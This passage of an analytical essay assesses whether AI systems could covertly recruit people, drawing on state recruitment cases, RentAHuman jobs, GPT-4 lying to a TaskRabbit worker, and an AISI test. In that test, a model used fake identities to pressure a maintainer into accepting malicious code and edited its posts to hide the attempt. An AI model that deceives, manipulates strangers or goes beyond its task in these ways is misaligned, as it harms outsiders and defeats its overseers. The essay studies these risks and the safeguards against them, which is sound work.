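There are three reasons not to find this too reassuring. First, police have identified hardly any of the handlers in the state cases, and a detective who found an AI's messages on a recruit's phone would probably suspect Moscow or Tehran before an AI. Second, a developer can switch off only the copies it controls. If someone stole a model, or its developer had published it for download, a copy could run on computers beyond the developer's reach, where it would be about as hard to stop as a handler in Russia. Third, an AI might take the risk anyway, because it misjudged the odds or expected to be retrained whatever it did. We cannot judge how likely that is from the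 record of state recruitment, because states' reasons for tolerating failure do not obviously apply to an AI.

### Is it the closest precedent?

The Islamic State directed attackers remotely before Russia did so on a large scale. From about 2014, its members in Syria and Iraq used encrypted apps to guide people in Europe, America and Asia whom they had never met, suggesting targets and encouraging them up to the attack. Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens and Seamus Hughes counted 38 plots and attacks in the United States inspired by the group between March 2014 and March 2017, and found that at least eight involved contact with these remote planners. The recruits were usually believers who knew whom they were serving, and few did it for money. An AI could perhaps recruit believers by pretending to share their cause, but it would have to keep convincing people who cared about that cause. Holding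 territory did not protect the Islamic State's planners for long, and several of the best-known died in air strikes.

Violence-as-a-service is a closer comparison, and it shows that hiring strangers for serious crimes doesn't require a state's budget. But the gangs lack a state's protection, and Europol's task force has arrested dozens of their recruiters.

Fraudsters recruit on a far larger scale. They advertise for "payment agents" who pass stolen money through their own bank accounts, and many of these "money mules" think they have an ordinary job. Europol said one operation in 2023 identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters. Fraud also brings in money. An AI with no money of its own would need income before it could pay arsonists, so its first recruits might look more like money mules than like the men at Leyton.

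Ordinary gig platforms are the closest match for lawful work, since customers there already hire strangers for small jobs and rarely explain why. These platforms have also long carried harmful jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) cites earlier research that found about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating accounts in bulk.

The closest precedent therefore depends on what the AI recruits people to do. State recruitment fits best if the AI recruits strangers to commit serious crimes for a client they cannot identify, because no other precedent combines hidden employers, small first tasks, escalation and so many court records. But an AI trying to stay unnoticed might mostly use people to rent premises, sign for deliveries or pass identity checks. For those tasks, the better precedents are money mules, gig work and the fake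 consultancies, whose recruits often believed they were writing for a private company.

### People who use AI to recruit

States already use AI in operations that rely on unwitting staff. In October 2026 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian influence campaign in Latin America, which its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Dark Clark". The operators appeared to control a supposed research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented person. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the centre's local employees apparently "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". They did real research, and much of what the centre published seems to have been their work rather than ChatGPT's.

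The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and to translate, edit and write reports for their superiors, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation* (Lautman, 2026). An AI might save a handler time in this way, but the Russian operators had set the campaign's aims. The same is true of the consultancy websites the FBI seized in June 2026, whose operators used AI-generated photographs. OpenAI can see how its customers use ChatGPT, so it is well placed to describe the work, but no court has tested its attribution to Russia.

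### AI systems that hire people

The best-known example of an AI directing a worker dates from early 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, an American research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to help it past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot. According to Boing Boing's *gpt 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023), the model had been told to reason out loud and wrote that it should not reveal what it was. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment.

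The model came up with the lie itself, but the researchers had the idea of hiring a person, which retellings often attribute to the AI. The critical essay *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* points out that they had given the model the task of getting a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and had supplied a debit card with $250 on it. The centre's log also shows that when the model got stuck at another CAPTCHA, a researcher replaced its reasoning with a hint to ask the worker again.

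By 2026 AI agents no longer needed researchers to set up an account for them. RentAHuman, a website where agents can hire people, opened in early February. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani founded it, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Semafor's *ai agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent helping to run a convention that detected the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more. The company's own profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat.

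Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 jobs publicly visible on the site on 20 February. They classified each job by how the customer had posted it, and two people independently judged whether it looked abusive. Customers had posted 99 of the jobs (32.7%) through software rather than the ordinary web page. A person can use that software too, but there were signs of automation, such as one account that posted 20 jobs with a typical gap of 28 seconds between them.

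The abusive jobs included creating email accounts in bulk, impersonating someone in job interviews and finding a named person in San Francisco. In another series, an automated system asked workers to phone a public library, check its opening hours and send the answer to a web address. This is harmless if the customer only wants the opening hours, but a worker given the same task for a military base would be doing what Iran's recruits did. The typical price across all 303 jobs was $25, about what EL paid Lavrynovych for graffiti. The site labelled the customer as human in 300 of the jobs, including every one that came through software, so workers could not tell whether a person or software had hired them.

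The study gives less support to the idea of an AI hiring people for its own ends. It calls its evidence of agents exceeding their users' wishes "suggestive". In one example, an agent advertised for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Krook quotes more of the advertisement, in which the agent calls the man "my human David". An agent ordering a drink for its own user is weak evidence that agents exceed their users' wishes.

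Customers had also filled only about 295 of the site's 12,049 places for workers, or 2.4%. (One of the study's tables gives the share as 0.8%.) One author followed an Instagram page as a job required and sent a screenshot, but was never accepted or paid. The Ars Technica reporter worked for two days and earned nothing. The sample covers only the site's first two weeks, so it is weak evidence of how many people AI agents hire now. It does suggest that AI customers can cheat workers as human handlers do, by letting them do the job before any duty to pay arises.

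### Can an AI talk people into things?

In experiments, AI systems have changed people's opinions. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties. The same year Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, but the more persuasive models also made more false statements.

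Agreeing with a political argument is very different from burning a car. The experiments did not offer anyone money to break the law, and ethics committees would be unlikely to allow one that did. Persuasion may also matter less than these results suggest, because most recruits in the state cases came for the money and needed little convincing. It could matter more when recruits refuse. Lavrynovych refused to put up posters and Granovsky refused to hurt anyone, and a more persuasive handler might have changed their minds.

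A chatbot can also encourage a crime without hiring anybody. Krook recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told an AI companion on the app Replika that he meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It called the plan "very wise" and told him he could do it. Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle in December 2021 (Krook mistakenly places the arrest at Buckingham Palace). The plan was Chail's own, so the case is evidence that an AI can strengthen someone's resolve, but not that it can recruit them.

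### The model that invented people to put pressure on a stranger

The nearest thing to an AI manipulating people for an unapproved purpose happened during a test in July 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked several models to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, but had left them connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, models took action against real people or organisations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 attempted by Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

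In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent real people files intended for them or their AI tools to run. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

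Like the recruiters in the state cases, Mythos 5 used a false identity to ask a stranger to do something that looked routine, and hid the purpose. But it did not offer anyone money, and it was trying to finish the task AISI had given it. In some runs, a faulty instruction had also led it to believe that there was no permitted way to succeed, though it behaved the same way in some runs without that fault.

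Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined how far the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the test. They replayed the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, even though it usually said the attack would harm someone when asked separately. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

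They then put eight models through 100 other simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer. Anthropic's newer models almost never did, but they also wrote more often that they might be in a test, so they may act differently outside tests. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret.

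When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account, rather than the harm. A person hired for a few dollars could open that account. The researchers did not test whether the model would hire someone, which would be useful to test in a simulation.

No publicly documented case shows an AI recruiting people for sabotage or espionage in pursuit of its own aims. Separate documented cases show parts of this behavior. GPT-4 lied to a hired worker, AI agents on RentAHuman pay people for errands, and Mythos 5 deceived strangers in ways nobody had asked for. A case could have gone undetected, since workers often cannot tell who hired them, but this is not evidence that one has occurred.

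### What safeguards would have to cover

Some existing protections would work whether the handler was a human or an AI. A warning against doing secret jobs for strangers covers both, but one that mentions only foreign intelligence services might not. Police who find an anonymous handler's messages could ask AI companies, as well as Telegram, whether they recognise the account or the text.

However, most of the offences in Britain's National Security Act depend on a link to a foreign power, and an AI acting for itself is not a foreign power. Prosecutors could still charge a recruit with arson, as they did Lavrynovych, but it is less clear whom they could charge for directing the recruit. Krook calls this a "responsibility gap", because an AI cannot have a guilty mind in law and its user may not have foreseen the crime. Krook proposes holding users and workers strictly liable (without proof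 of intent) for risks that are common knowledge. That seems reasonable for a user who gives an AI agent a bank card and no supervision, but it is harsh on workers, who may have been told that their customer is human.

Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that platforms label AI customers accurately, require a person to approve risky jobs and stop customers from cancelling payment once work has begun. They also wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 jobs with one false alarm. The rules would probably do worse on new jobs, because they were written after studying these ones. An advertisement like EL's, for someone to put up leaflets, might pass most of the rules.

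Platform rules also cannot bind an AI that advertises on Telegram instead. Its developer or user can act earlier by requiring a person's approval before the AI spends money or contacts strangers, and by keeping records that someone checks. These measures could work while the AI runs on computers its developer controls, but they would have little effect on Privet Bot, whose operator answers to nobody in the West.
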